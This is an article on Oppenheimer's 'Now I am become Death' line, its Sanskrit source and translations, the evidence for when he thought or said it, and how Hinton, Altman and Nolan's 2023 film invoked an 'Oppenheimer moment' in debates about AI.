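# Oppenheimer's "Now I am become Death" and the "Oppenheimer moment" in debates about AI

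## What Oppenheimer said, when he said it, and what the verse means

"Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds" is J. Robert Oppenheimer's English version of part of a verse in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna persuades the prince Arjuna to fight in a war. Oppenheimer, an American physicist, directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico during the Second World War. The laboratory designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the US government's atomic weapons programme. The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The government denied Oppenheimer security clearance in 1954, and he died of throat cancer in 1967, as American Heritage's *I Am Become Death…* (2026) recounts. In the 2020s people arguing about artificial intelligence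 took up the line and the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", a slogan for a time when the makers or regulators of a technology must face its dangers.

Most people know the line from a clip of a 1965 NBC documentary, *The Decision to Drop the Bomb*, in which a haggard Oppenheimer described the reaction to the explosion. He said that a few people laughed, a few cried, and most were silent. He then said, "I remembered the line from the Hindu scripture", and explained that Vishnu is trying to persuade the prince to do his duty and takes on a many-armed form to impress him. After reciting the line, he added, "I suppose we all thought that, one way or another." The historian of nuclear weapons Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Oppenheimer and the Gita* that the clip is the only recording of Oppenheimer saying the words. In it, Oppenheimer says that he remembered the line, but he does not claim to have said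 anything at the time.

### Spoken, thought, or told to a reporter

There is almost no evidence that Oppenheimer spoke the line aloud as the fireball rose, though popular accounts often say he did. His brother Frank, a physicist who was with him at the test, remembered that they both simply said "It worked," according to Fortune (2023). Dhruva Jaishankar notes in Contingent Magazine that other people at the test do not recall hearing the line either.

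The claim that Oppenheimer *thought* of the line is better supported, though it rests on his own later word. He gave his fullest account in February 1960, when the journalist Robert Cahn interviewed him for the *Saturday Evening Post*. In the transcript, the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2025), he says the line came to mind when he saw the light of the bomb. He was facing away from the tower, to the left of a door, looking out toward Mockingbird Gap, and first noticed the whole desert lit up in gold. Such details could come from a real memory, or he could have added them over a dozen years of telling the story, which was well enough known by then that Cahn asked for it. The transcript may also contain errors, since no copy of the tape is known and the American Institute of Physics' *Robert Oppenheimer on the Manhattan Project* describes the replies as reasonably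 complete but not always correctly transcribed (Arjuna appears as "Argina").

Still, he was certainly thinking about the Gita in those months. He quoted it at the Los Alamos memorial service for President Roosevelt in April 1945, and two days before Trinity he shared his translation of some Sanskrit lines with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. He could easily have thought of the verse, though nobody can now check whether he did.

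William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who interviewed Oppenheimer at Los Alamos a few hours after the test, later said he had heard the line that day. In his 1959 book *Men and Atoms*, he wrote that he would never forget the "shattering impact" of the words. *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Hijiya, 2000) examines Laurence's earlier accounts. His story of 27 September 1945 gives Oppenheimer's reaction to the explosion ("terrifying") but omits the line, as does his 1946 book on the bomb, *Dawn Over Zero*. It is hard to see why a reporter would withhold such a striking quotation for fourteen years, and by 1959 he could have read it in several places. Laurence may have been telling the truth, but his claim adds little support to Oppenheimer's own account.

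The earliest printing Hijiya could find is in *Time* magazine of 8 November 1948, more than three years after the test, where the line reads "shatterer of worlds". Nobody seems to have found an earlier one. Physics Today's *Oppenheimer reflects on his early career* (2026) still calls the *Time* profile the first documented appearance, but it cites Hijiya, so it is not independent evidence.

"Shatterer" was the usual word for the next decade. Robert Jungk's popular history *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956 and in English in 1958, made the line famous and paired it with another verse from the Gita, about the radiance of a thousand suns. A profile excerpted by Longreads (2023), evidently Lincoln Barnett's in *Life* of 10 October 1949, already pairs the two verses, which casts doubt on Hijiya's suspicion that this longer version came from Jungk's own interview with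 Oppenheimer and might be a later elaboration. In Jungk's account, the "shatterer" line came to Oppenheimer as the cloud rose, but in 1960 Oppenheimer said it came at the first flash.

If the typist heard correctly, the Cahn transcript has Oppenheimer saying "I am become death the destroyer of worlds" five years before the 1965 broadcast, to which his use of "destroyer" is usually dated. The American Institute of Physics' *The AIP Oppenheimer interviews* (2026) announced the transcript's public release only in April 2026, which may be why the later date persisted.

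### The scene in the Gita

The Gita is a dialogue inside a much longer epic, the Mahabharata, about two families of princely cousins who go to war over a kingdom. Arjuna, a celebrated archer, rides out between the armies, sees relatives, friends and teachers in the enemy ranks, and refuses to fight. His charioteer, who is the god Krishna in human form, spends most of the Gita's eighteen chapters persuading him to fight.

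Hijiya picks out the arguments in the Gita that he thinks mattered to Oppenheimer. Arjuna belongs to the warrior class, so fighting is his duty, and the Gita holds that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. Krishna decides who lives and who dies, so Arjuna should act without attachment to the result. Devotion to Krishna will save Arjuna's soul. Partway through the Gita, Arjuna asks to see Krishna as he really is. Krishna grants him divine sight, and the vision is as bright as a thousand suns rising together. In the verse Oppenheimer quoted, Krishna then explains what he himself has come to do. In the next verse, he says that he has already slain the men Arjuna is to fight and that Arjuna need only be the instrument. After more teaching, Arjuna agrees to fight.

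Readers of the Gita have long disagreed over whether it permits real killing. Gandhi read the battle as an allegory of the struggle inside each person. Oppenheimer seems to have taken it more literally.

### Gita 11.32, word by word

*Why Oppenheimer Read the Bhagavad-gita when the First Atomic Bomb Exploded* (Gregory, 2023) gives the whole verse in transliterated Sanskrit. The breakdown below restores the standard accents.

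| Sanskrit | Literal sense |
|---|---|
| *kālo 'smi* | time I am |
| *loka-kṣaya-kṛt* | maker of the destruction of the world |
| *pravṛddho* | grown, matured, mighty |
| *lokān samāhartum* | to gather in (that is, annihilate) the worlds or the people |
| *iha pravṛttaḥ* | here, at work |
| *ṛte 'pi tvāṃ* | even without you |
| *na bhaviṣyanti sarve* | all will cease to be |
| *ye 'vasthitāḥ pratyanīkeṣu yodhāḥ* | the warriors who stand in the opposing ranks |

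Oppenheimer's line covers only the first three rows. What he left out is the part addressed to Arjuna, which carries the argument: these men will die whether or not you fight. (Some translators take *ṛte 'pi tvāṃ* as "except for you", so that Krishna is promising Arjuna survival. The version Gregory prints does this.)

People argue about the first word, *kāla*, which most translators since the first English version have translated as "Time". Hijiya lists the older translations, Eastern Eye quotes the one by the Indian philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, and a reader's comment under Wellerstein's essay quotes the one by the Sanskritist J. A. B. van Buitenen.

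| Translator | Date | Rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Wilkins | 1785 | "Time" |
| Arthur Ryder | 1929 | "Death am I, and my present task / Destruction" |
| Franklin Edgerton | 1944 | "Time (Death)" |
| Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan | 1948 | "Time am I, world destroying, grown mature" |
| J. A. B. van Buitenen | 1997 edition | "I am Time grown old to destroy the world" |
| Oppenheimer | 1965 | "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds" |

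Oppenheimer said "Death" where the verse has *kāla*, "time", mostly because he followed the wording of Ryder, who taught him Sanskrit at Berkeley in the 1930s. Hijiya calls Ryder's choice "a little peculiar but defensible". In the verse, time has grown old and is now consuming everyone on the field, and the passing of so much time implies death. *Kāla* can also mean the time of one's death, or Death as a person. Edgerton's translation uses brackets to give both meanings, which is a fair compromise.

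Others are less forgiving. Howard Morland, in the comment under Wellerstein's essay that quotes van Buitenen, points out that where English versions of the Gita have "death" the Sanskrit word is generally *mṛtyu*, so the poet had a plainer word available and did not use it here. Conal Boyce, in an abstract included in Language Log's *Oppenheimer, Einstein, the Atom bomb, Hiroshima, time, death, and the Bhagavad Gita*, thinks this verse and the next resemble the "block universe" of relativity, in which past and future events are equally real and the future is as fixed as the past. On this reading, Krishna can say that the warriors are already dead because, seen from outside time, they are. Boyce argues that Ryder's jingling verse hides this, even from a physicist as sharp as Oppenheimer. The comparison with relativity is a stretch as an account of what an ancient poet meant, but "Time" still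 suits Krishna's argument better than "Death", because it names a process that nobody on the field can stop rather than a killer.

Devdutt Pattanaik goes further in *Oppenheimer's Gita* (Mid-day, 2023), calling "Death" a mistranslation made for effect that let Ryder and Oppenheimer be equated with the biblical God who burns sinful cities. But Ryder published his version in 1929, before the atomic bomb existed, so he could not have chosen the word to dramatise it.

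The wording "I am become" is Oppenheimer's own, as Ryder has "am I". It is an old form of "I have become", from when English used "be" rather than "have" to form the perfect tense of verbs of motion and change. Open Culture (2023) collects parallels from Shakespeare, the Bible and Tennyson, whose Ulysses says "I am become a name". Jaishankar thinks Tennyson may have been the model. The Sanskrit verb, *asmi*, just means "I am", and nothing in the verse corresponds to "now". The nearest thing to "become" is *pravṛddho*, "grown". The change matters because a modern listener hears someone *turning into* Death, and may easily suppose that this is Oppenheimer.

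He also names Vishnu as the speaker, but Krishna speaks the verse. Wellerstein suggests that "Vishnu" might be technically correct, since Krishna is the eighth avatar (earthly form) of Vishnu. Oppenheimer made the same slip in 1960, when he also said the Gita had thirty chapters. He was quoting an old favourite from memory.

### Who is the destroyer?

Wellerstein argues that Oppenheimer is Arjuna in the quotation, a reluctant human drawn into a war by something much larger. The bomb takes the role of the god who reveals himself and announces destruction, and Oppenheimer witnesses it. In the usual reading, which Wellerstein rejects, Oppenheimer is calling himself the destroyer of worlds, in horror or in pride. Wellerstein extends the parallel to the verse's phrase "even without you". The target cities were still standing partly because planners had reserved them for the atomic bomb and kept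 them off the firebombing lists, so without the bomb, conventional raids would probably have burned them.

Oppenheimer's retellings mostly support this. In 1965 he introduced the line by saying that the god wants the prince to do his duty. In 1960 he spent longer on duty than on destruction. In his telling, Arjuna "started out as a pacifist", and the state of a man's soul depends on whether he does his duty, not on whether he does harm.

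Two of Oppenheimer's remarks give the popular reading some support. He closes the 1965 clip by saying "we all thought that", and if "that" means the line itself, he is attributing the god's words to the people who made the bomb. In the American Institute of Physics transcript, he says he always remembered the line because a student who read it with him at Berkeley remarked that this must be how a young man feels "behind the wheel of a powerful car". That joke, which had stayed with him for decades, puts a human being in Krishna's place, enjoying the power. But the popular reading leaves out the scene in which the line is spoken, which Oppenheimer himself nearly always supplied.

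Jaishankar, who also sees Oppenheimer as Arjuna, mentions the more cynical possibility that Oppenheimer used the quotation to justify his part in the bomb or to push responsibility onto someone else. This is compatible with the Arjuna reading, because a man who sees himself as the instrument of a god can use that belief to excuse what he did.

### Duty as a code

Hijiya bases his account of Oppenheimer on this. Oppenheimer had attended a meeting of pacifists as a student, and after the war he called nuclear weapons instruments of aggression and terror. Yet he built the bomb, supported its use on a city, and said to the end of his life that he had done the right thing. Hijiya argues that the Gita gave him a code by which he should do the job that belonged to his station, not fix his heart on the outcome, and trust that this would bring some peace of mind. Hijiya says Oppenheimer used philosophy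 "as an anodyne for the pangs of conscience".

The evidence is circumstantial, as Hijiya acknowledges. Oppenheimer never claimed that the Gita had decided anything for him, but he did say it was important to him. He told Frank in 1933 that it was "very easy and quite marvelous", kept a worn copy within reach of his desk, gave copies to friends, and in 1963 put it on a list of the ten books that had most shaped his outlook. He also spoke in terms of duty. When Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, pressed him to name security risks in 1943, Oppenheimer told him, "You are persistent and it is your duty". He said his own duty was to protect innocent colleagues, and allowed that a Russian in the affair was probably doing his duty to his country. At his security hearing in 1954 he said of Los Alamos, "I did my job which was the job I was supposed to do."

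In a 1947 lecture, Oppenheimer warned against a scientist assuming responsibility for "the fruits of his work". The Gita repeatedly uses "fruits" to mean the consequences of an action, and Oppenheimer used the word in the same sense. This is better evidence of the Gita's influence on him than his talk of doing his job, since many people who have never read the Gita talk that way.

Wellerstein, who relies on Hijiya for everything else about the Gita, is not fully persuaded. He considers the thesis "a heavyweight philosophical solution" to the lightweight problem that people are inconsistent. He points to Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test and is remembered for saying afterward, "Now we're all sons-of-bitches." Bainbridge was just as ambivalent, and nobody looks to scripture to explain it. Harold Cherniss, a friend from Oppenheimer's Berkeley years, gave a simpler explanation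 even for the Sanskrit, saying in a 1979 interview held by the Nuclear Museum that Oppenheimer took it up because he loved a challenge.

Hijiya's thesis can also be made to fit almost any behavior. Under this thesis, Oppenheimer was keeping to his station when he deferred to politicians and acting as a prince in his own realm when he was arrogant with physicists. Hijiya also grants that Oppenheimer had ordinary reasons to build the bomb: to end the war, stop fascism, and solve a problem he found "technically sweet". It is hard to say what the Gita adds to these reasons except words that helped him live with them.

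The 1960 transcript, which Hijiya did not use, confirms his view that Oppenheimer took the Gita to be about duty. It weakens his claim that Oppenheimer paid little attention to the Gita's teaching that death is an illusion because the soul survives. In the transcript, Oppenheimer summed up Krishna's message partly in the words "Real harm cannot be done by man", which is close to that teaching. He was paraphrasing Krishna and may not have believed the teaching, but he had noticed it.

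### Scientists build, statesmen decide

Oppenheimer firmly believed that scientists should give mankind power and that others should decide how to use it. He told the Los Alamos staff in November 1945 that a scientist believes it is good to hand mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world". When the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition against dropping the bomb on a Japanese city, Oppenheimer forbade its circulation at Los Alamos. Edward Teller recalled that his reason was that the country's fate was in the hands of conscientious leaders who had information the scientists lacked. Oppenheimer later said that scientists "didn't know beans" about whether Japan would surrender without the bomb.

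In practice Oppenheimer also took positions on policy. After the war he worked for international control of atomic weapons, and in 1949 he advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly because it would extend a policy of exterminating civilians. Even during the war his technical advice had political weight. In the summer of 1945 the government asked a panel of four scientists, including him, about using the bomb on a city. As he recalled it, they answered that being scientists did not qualify them to decide, but they also advised that a demonstration over empty ground, which he called a "firecracker over the desert", would not impress anyone. That engineering opinion removed the main alternative to bombing a city.

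In 1960 Oppenheimer defended the division of labour to Cahn. "It never was our decision, anyway," he said, describing officials who had made their recommendation before asking the scientists and assumed the scientists would go along. But he added that if he had known in 1945 what he later learned about the Japanese government, he would have wanted at the very least a much more explicit warning, and he thought he would have tried for a negotiated peace without using the bomb. He had also changed his mind about the firecracker demonstration. After Trinity it had occurred to him, "but not vividly", that so enormous a light might have been enough to impress an enemy who was ready to be impressed.

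## Why Hinton and Altman are compared with Oppenheimer

Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman have both used Oppenheimer's words to explain their work on AI, but neither seems to have quoted the Gita line about himself. Hinton is a computer scientist who spent about fifty years on neural networks, programs that learn skills by analysing data, and his research underlies today's AI systems. He used to cite Oppenheimer's remark that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and has paraphrased Oppenheimer on why discoveries happen. Journalists went further, most directly in the title of a 2023 profile that called Altman the Oppenheimer of our age.

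### The "technically sweet" testimony

Oppenheimer used the phrase on 13 April 1954, while he was trying to keep his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, had suspended the clearance the previous December and revoked it after a closed four-week hearing. One allegation was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the department vacated the decision only in December 2022.

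The testimony, which Polenberg (2002) reprints in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, concerns events in October 1949. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the commission asked its committee of outside advisers, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The committee unanimously advised against an all-out effort. Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer told the hearing that the committee had objected because its members "did not like the weapon", not because they thought it impossible to build.

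By early 1951 Edward Teller and others had much better ideas for making the hydrogen bomb work. Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known then what it knew by 1951. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only once it works. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, and he did not think anybody had opposed making it. According to Oppenheimer, the committee never raised the moral and political issues again in its later reports on the hydrogen bomb.

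This is candid, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. If the advisers objected because they disliked the weapon, a neater design should not have changed their minds. They had also argued about the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build it, which is the reverse of the order he described. Oppenheimer had a reason to play down his scruples to a board considering whether he had obstructed the programme, and he admitted that other members of the committee might not agree with him. Not everyone at Los Alamos was content to go on making the atomic bomb, either. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having one.

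### Hinton's half of the sentence

Hinton gave a similar answer years before he became known for his warnings. At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

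Raffi Khatchadourian overheard the exchange and described it in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He called the word "sweet" an echo of Oppenheimer and quoted the 1954 sentence in full. Khatchadourian made this connection himself, though Hinton's later remarks suggest that he was right. A writer on the London Review of Books blog instead took the answer as a mild retort to the questioner and a hint that society should not rely on fallible individuals to restrain themselves.

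In 2015 Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but the much larger systems that Google and OpenAI built in 2022 changed his mind. He left Google in spring 2023, after more than a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times (2023) that a part of him regretted his life's work. He also said that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. According to the article, he no longer gives that answer.

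The newspaper calls this a paraphrase, but the version it prints matches Oppenheimer's testimony word for word until it stops, just before the part about arguing afterwards. Without that part, the quotation is about the temptation of an appealing problem. The missing part adds that people argue about what to do with a technology only after it has succeeded. Hinton has dropped the quotation, but the full version describes his own career rather well. He took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for their company. His public campaign over what to do about the technology began after it had succeeded.

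Hinton's regret is milder than much of the coverage implied. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the interview that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to", omitting the qualifier "a part of him". After expressing his regret, Hinton offered what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He evidently did not think much of this argument, since he called it an excuse.

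When Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, a reporter asked him about regrets. He distinguished guilt over doing something you knew was wrong from regret over something that may turn out badly but that you would do again in the same circumstances. He said he had only the second kind, and worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. He has also said that it is "far too late" to stop AI, the phrase in the headline of WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for the New Yorker Radio Hour.

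### Altman and inevitability

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would earn start-up-style pay if it succeeded. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

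The argument is the same as the one that set off the original Manhattan Project, with Google in place of Germany. OpenAI's founders, however, vowed to do their research in the open, with no "retreat to a top-secret lab in the New Mexico desert", in the words of The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* By 2023 the company was keeping the details of its main models secret, which made it more like the Manhattan Project than its founders had intended.

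Altman made his best-known allusion to Oppenheimer in 2019, when he told the reporter Cade Metz that "technology happens because it is possible." Metz published the conversation in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (2023), which also reports that Altman compared OpenAI's ambition with that of the Manhattan Project. A Guardian column, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), describes the remark about technology as a conscious paraphrase of Oppenheimer and treats it as a Silicon Valley mantra.

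Judging by the wording alone, the most likely source is the epigraph to Richard Rhodes's 1986 history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In the epigraph, which Today in Science History reproduces, Oppenheimer says that scientists find the deep things "because it was possible to find them", not because they are useful.

If this is the source, Altman changed its meaning. Oppenheimer was talking about discovery. The facts of nature exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and someone will probably find them once the tools exist. A technology, however, needs people to pay for it, build it and decide to release it. Microsoft, for example, could have declined to invest the $1 billion in OpenAI that it had agreed to shortly before Altman made the remark.

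Oppenheimer came closer to Altman's meaning in *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945), delivered to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists that November. He said the scientists had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing". So Altman is right about Oppenheimer's general outlook. But Oppenheimer had just listed several more ordinary motives, all of which he said he had voiced at one time or another. They included fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the belief that the bomb had the best chance of "leading to a reasonable solution" in the United States. That last motive is close to Altman's case for someone other than Google.

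The atomic bomb is a poor example of technology that develops on its own. The US government spent two billion dollars on it, by Oppenheimer's figure, because the country was at war.

Altman returned to the subject in 2025 on *This Past Weekend*, a podcast by the comedian Theo Von. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* reports that he compared creating advanced AI to developing the atomic bomb. He then said that no one can predict the future and turned to "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb". Altman tends to use the Manhattan Project to convey size and ambition rather than the remorse Hinton's readers might expect.

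### Two magazine profiles

New York Magazine made the comparison in the title of Elizabeth Weil's 2023 profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. The subheading reads, "OpenAI's CEO thinks he knows our future. What do we know about him?" Weil opens with Altman on stage beside the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield at an event about wisdom and technology. The framing concerns how much influence one man has acquired and how little the public knows about him, and has little to do with bombs.

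Altman seemed surprised by his position too. Fortune (2023) quoted him from the interview calling himself "a midwestern Jew from an awkward childhood at best". He also said that something like OpenAI is supposed to be a government project, which is a fair objection to Weil's title.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026, after eighteen months of reporting. StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, a summary of a podcast interview with Marantz, mentions the "Manhattan Project for AI" pitch but is mostly about whether colleagues could trust Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who became OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board detailed memos about his concerns before it fired Altman in 2023.

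Altman's removal from OpenAI parallels Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing rather than his work at Los Alamos. Each man faced a panel that was deciding whether to trust him. The government's verdict ended Oppenheimer's career as an official adviser, whereas Altman was back in charge within a week.

### Testing the comparison

| | Oppenheimer | Hinton | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Physicist who directed a laboratory | Research scientist | Company executive |
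| Worked under | The US government | Universities, then Google | A company board and investors |
| Setting | World War, with fear of a German bomb | Academic curiosity, later commercial research | Commercial competition |
| Main warnings | After the atomic bomb, before the hydrogen bomb | After the technology worked | Before OpenAI existed, and since |

Oppenheimer's work at Los Alamos was more like Altman's than Hinton's, though Hinton looks like the better match because he is a scientist. Oppenheimer led a large team that turned known physics into a weapon, and in his *Address to the American Philosophical Society* (1945) he said that Los Alamos had produced "little fundamental discovery". But much of Altman's job, such as raising money and making deals, would have fallen to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the whole Manhattan Project.

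Hinton has more in common with Leo Szilard. As The New Yorker recounts, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Like Hinton, he had the basic idea long before anyone could use it and raised his objections late, petitioning to limit the bomb's use only when it was nearly ready. Journalists probably choose Oppenheimer because far more readers have heard of him.

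The comparison is weakest on public service and war. Oppenheimer worked for an elected government, which decided how to use the bomb and later shut him out, whereas no government commissioned ChatGPT. Hinton left the United States for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he opposes what he calls "robot soldiers". Like Oppenheimer after 1945, he became a sought-after adviser. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, reports that Musk and the White House both asked for his advice within days of his leaving Google. But he held no office comparable to Oppenheimer's as chair of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee.

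A defender of the comparison could reply that competition now drives AI development as war drove work on the bomb. Hinton told The New York Times that Google and Microsoft were in a race that might be impossible to stop. Oppenheimer conceded in his farewell speech that the fear of losing the war "wore off a little" as victory became certain, and the work went on regardless. This is a reasonable point about momentum, but the stakes are not equal, since a company that falls behind loses customers, while a country that fell behind in 1943 might have lost the war.

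Hinton and Altman differ from each other in their warnings as much as they differ from Oppenheimer. Four months after Trinity, Oppenheimer told the American Philosophical Society that the bomb was "an evil thing" by the standards of the world he grew up in. He still gave "an unalterable 'yes'" to the question of whether it is good to learn about the world, and he urged international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 he guided the drafting of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for such control. Rhodes considers the report Oppenheimer's greatest achievement after the bomb, in a lecture reproduced in the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*.

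Like Oppenheimer, Hinton spoke up after he had done the work. In 2023 he said that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. This demand was not a worked-out plan like the 1946 report.

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI to build it. Nothing in the history of the atomic bomb resembles this order of events. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because Oppenheimer advised against it and then, once the design improved, advised the government on how to proceed.

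Oppenheimer seems never to have said that he regretted building the atomic bomb, although many people assume that he came to regret it. Hijiya collects the remarks that come closest, in which Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin", that he had blood on his hands, and that making armaments was "the devil's work". But in 1965 he was still defending his work on the bomb. His stated misgivings were about how the government used it and about the weapons that followed. In 1954 he said that the world would be somewhat safer if neither side had developed the hydrogen bomb.

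In 2023 Hinton said that a part of him regretted his life's work, which is more regret than Oppenheimer is known to have expressed. Hinton's answer after the Nobel Prize, that he feared the consequences but would do the same again, is much closer to what Oppenheimer said.

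## The 2023 film and the different meanings of "Oppenheimer moment"

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) opened on 21 July 2023, a few months after Hinton left Google. It won the Academy Award for best picture and introduced the Gita line to a large new audience. While promoting it, Nolan said that AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment", and he took this to mean that the people who make AI should accept responsibility for it. Others have since used the phrase to argue for building AI weapons and for putting the state rather than companies in charge of powerful AI.

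### The line in the film

The line occurs twice in the film, though some accounts mention only the first. The shooting script has both, and Mitchell (2023), in *More from 'Oppenheimer' Script, Now Published*, found that the published screenplay follows the film's dialogue and voice-overs very closely.

The film first uses the line in a bedroom scene set in the 1930s. Jean Tatlock, Oppenheimer's lover, pulls the Gita from his shelf, opens it in front of him during sex and tells him to translate. He starts to explain that Vishnu is revealing his many-armed self, but she tells him to read the words, and he reads the line. Loud and Clear Reviews' *Oppenheimer* points out that Nolan clearly made this scene up.

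The second is at Trinity. Light fills the desert in silence, Oppenheimer pulls off his goggles to watch the fireball, and he speaks the line in voice-over before the shock wave arrives. A moment later his brother Frank says quietly, "It worked." Nolan chose the better-supported account, in which Oppenheimer only thought the line and didn't say it aloud, and gave Frank the words that the real Frank remembered.

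Nolan is less careful with the line's meaning. In the bedroom, Tatlock interrupts before Oppenheimer can mention the prince or his duty, and at Trinity the line has no introduction. Nolan told Mecklin (2023), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wanted to tell the story from Oppenheimer's point of view, and he wrote Oppenheimer's scenes in the script in the first person. A viewer who hears Oppenheimer's inner voice say "I am become Death" will naturally suppose that he means himself. This is the popular reading, and the film has probably strengthened it.

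### Three scenes and their parallels with AI

Jennet Conant, who has written a history of Los Alamos, says in Alta that the film "eerily mirrors the present moment" of anxiety about AI. Three scenes invite the comparison, and they vary in historical accuracy. Griffith (2023) checks parts of all three against the record in *A Manhattan Project historian comments on 'Oppenheimer'*.

| Scene | Documented | Invented or changed |
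|---|---|---|
| Groves asks whether the test could set fire to the atmosphere | Hans Bethe put the chance "near zero", and Emil Konopinski checked the calculations | Oppenheimer takes the problem to Einstein |
| Oppenheimer tells President Truman he has blood on his hands | The meeting took place, and Truman reacted with contempt | Truman says "crybaby" as Oppenheimer leaves; he actually wrote it in a letter almost a year later |
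| Oppenheimer tells Einstein that they did start a chain reaction | The nuclear arms race he has in mind | The conversation |

The fear of igniting the atmosphere first drew Nolan to the subject. He told Mecklin that the scientists could not completely rule out destroying all life on Earth, and "they went ahead anyway." In the script, Groves hears that the chances are near zero and answers, "Zero would be nice." AI developers who carry on with work they think could end in catastrophe are making a similar choice.

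Griffith thinks the film makes too much of the episode. The parallel with AI is also looser than it looks, and the difference is hardly reassuring. Groves had a calculation of the risk, because Bethe could use known physics to work out whether a fire in the air would sustain itself, and a second physicist could check the answer. Nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of a highly capable AI system, so estimates of the danger are matters of judgement, and informed people disagree about them enormously.

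In the second scene, Truman tells Oppenheimer that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Accounts of what Truman really said vary, but the line raises the question of how to divide blame between a developer and a user, which also comes up about AI.

The closing scene turns the ignition problem into a metaphor for the nuclear arms race. Oppenheimer reminds Einstein of their old fear of a chain reaction that would destroy the world and says, "I believe we did." He then imagines the world's growing nuclear arsenals. Griffith does not recall reading that the two men discussed ignition. The subject was outside Einstein's expertise, and discussing it with him would have been a serious breach of security. Nolan half admits that he invented the conversation by having a Senate aide remark, just before the scene, that nobody knows what the two men said that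 day. People who worry about an AI race can still use the metaphor, because the nuclear arms race was real.

### Nolan on responsibility

Nolan's remark about AI researchers seems to date from a preview in New York on the weekend of 15 July 2023, held for the anniversary of the Trinity test. The panel, listed in a video of the event, *Director Christopher Nolan on What Congress Should Take Away From the Film*, included Kai Bird, co-author of the biography on which Nolan based the film; Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos; and the physicist Kip Thorne. According to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'*, the moderator, Chuck Todd, asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer. Nolan said he hoped so, and that when he talks to leading AI researchers, "they literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment.'" He said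 much the same in an August radio interview carried in WNYC's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*.

Nolan named none of the researchers, and it is hard to find one who had publicly used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" before he reported it. Hinton's "technically sweet" paraphrase comes closest. Nolan may well have heard the phrase in private, but the claim that AI researchers talk this way depends on his account.

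Weiss, who attended the screening, reports the rest of Nolan's answer in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*. Nolan said the researchers were looking to Oppenheimer's story to work out what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. He called it a cautionary tale without "easy answers". He was most worried about AI being used in defence systems and eventually being put in charge of nuclear weapons. He said that if people are allowed to treat AI as separate from those who program and use it, "then we're doomed".

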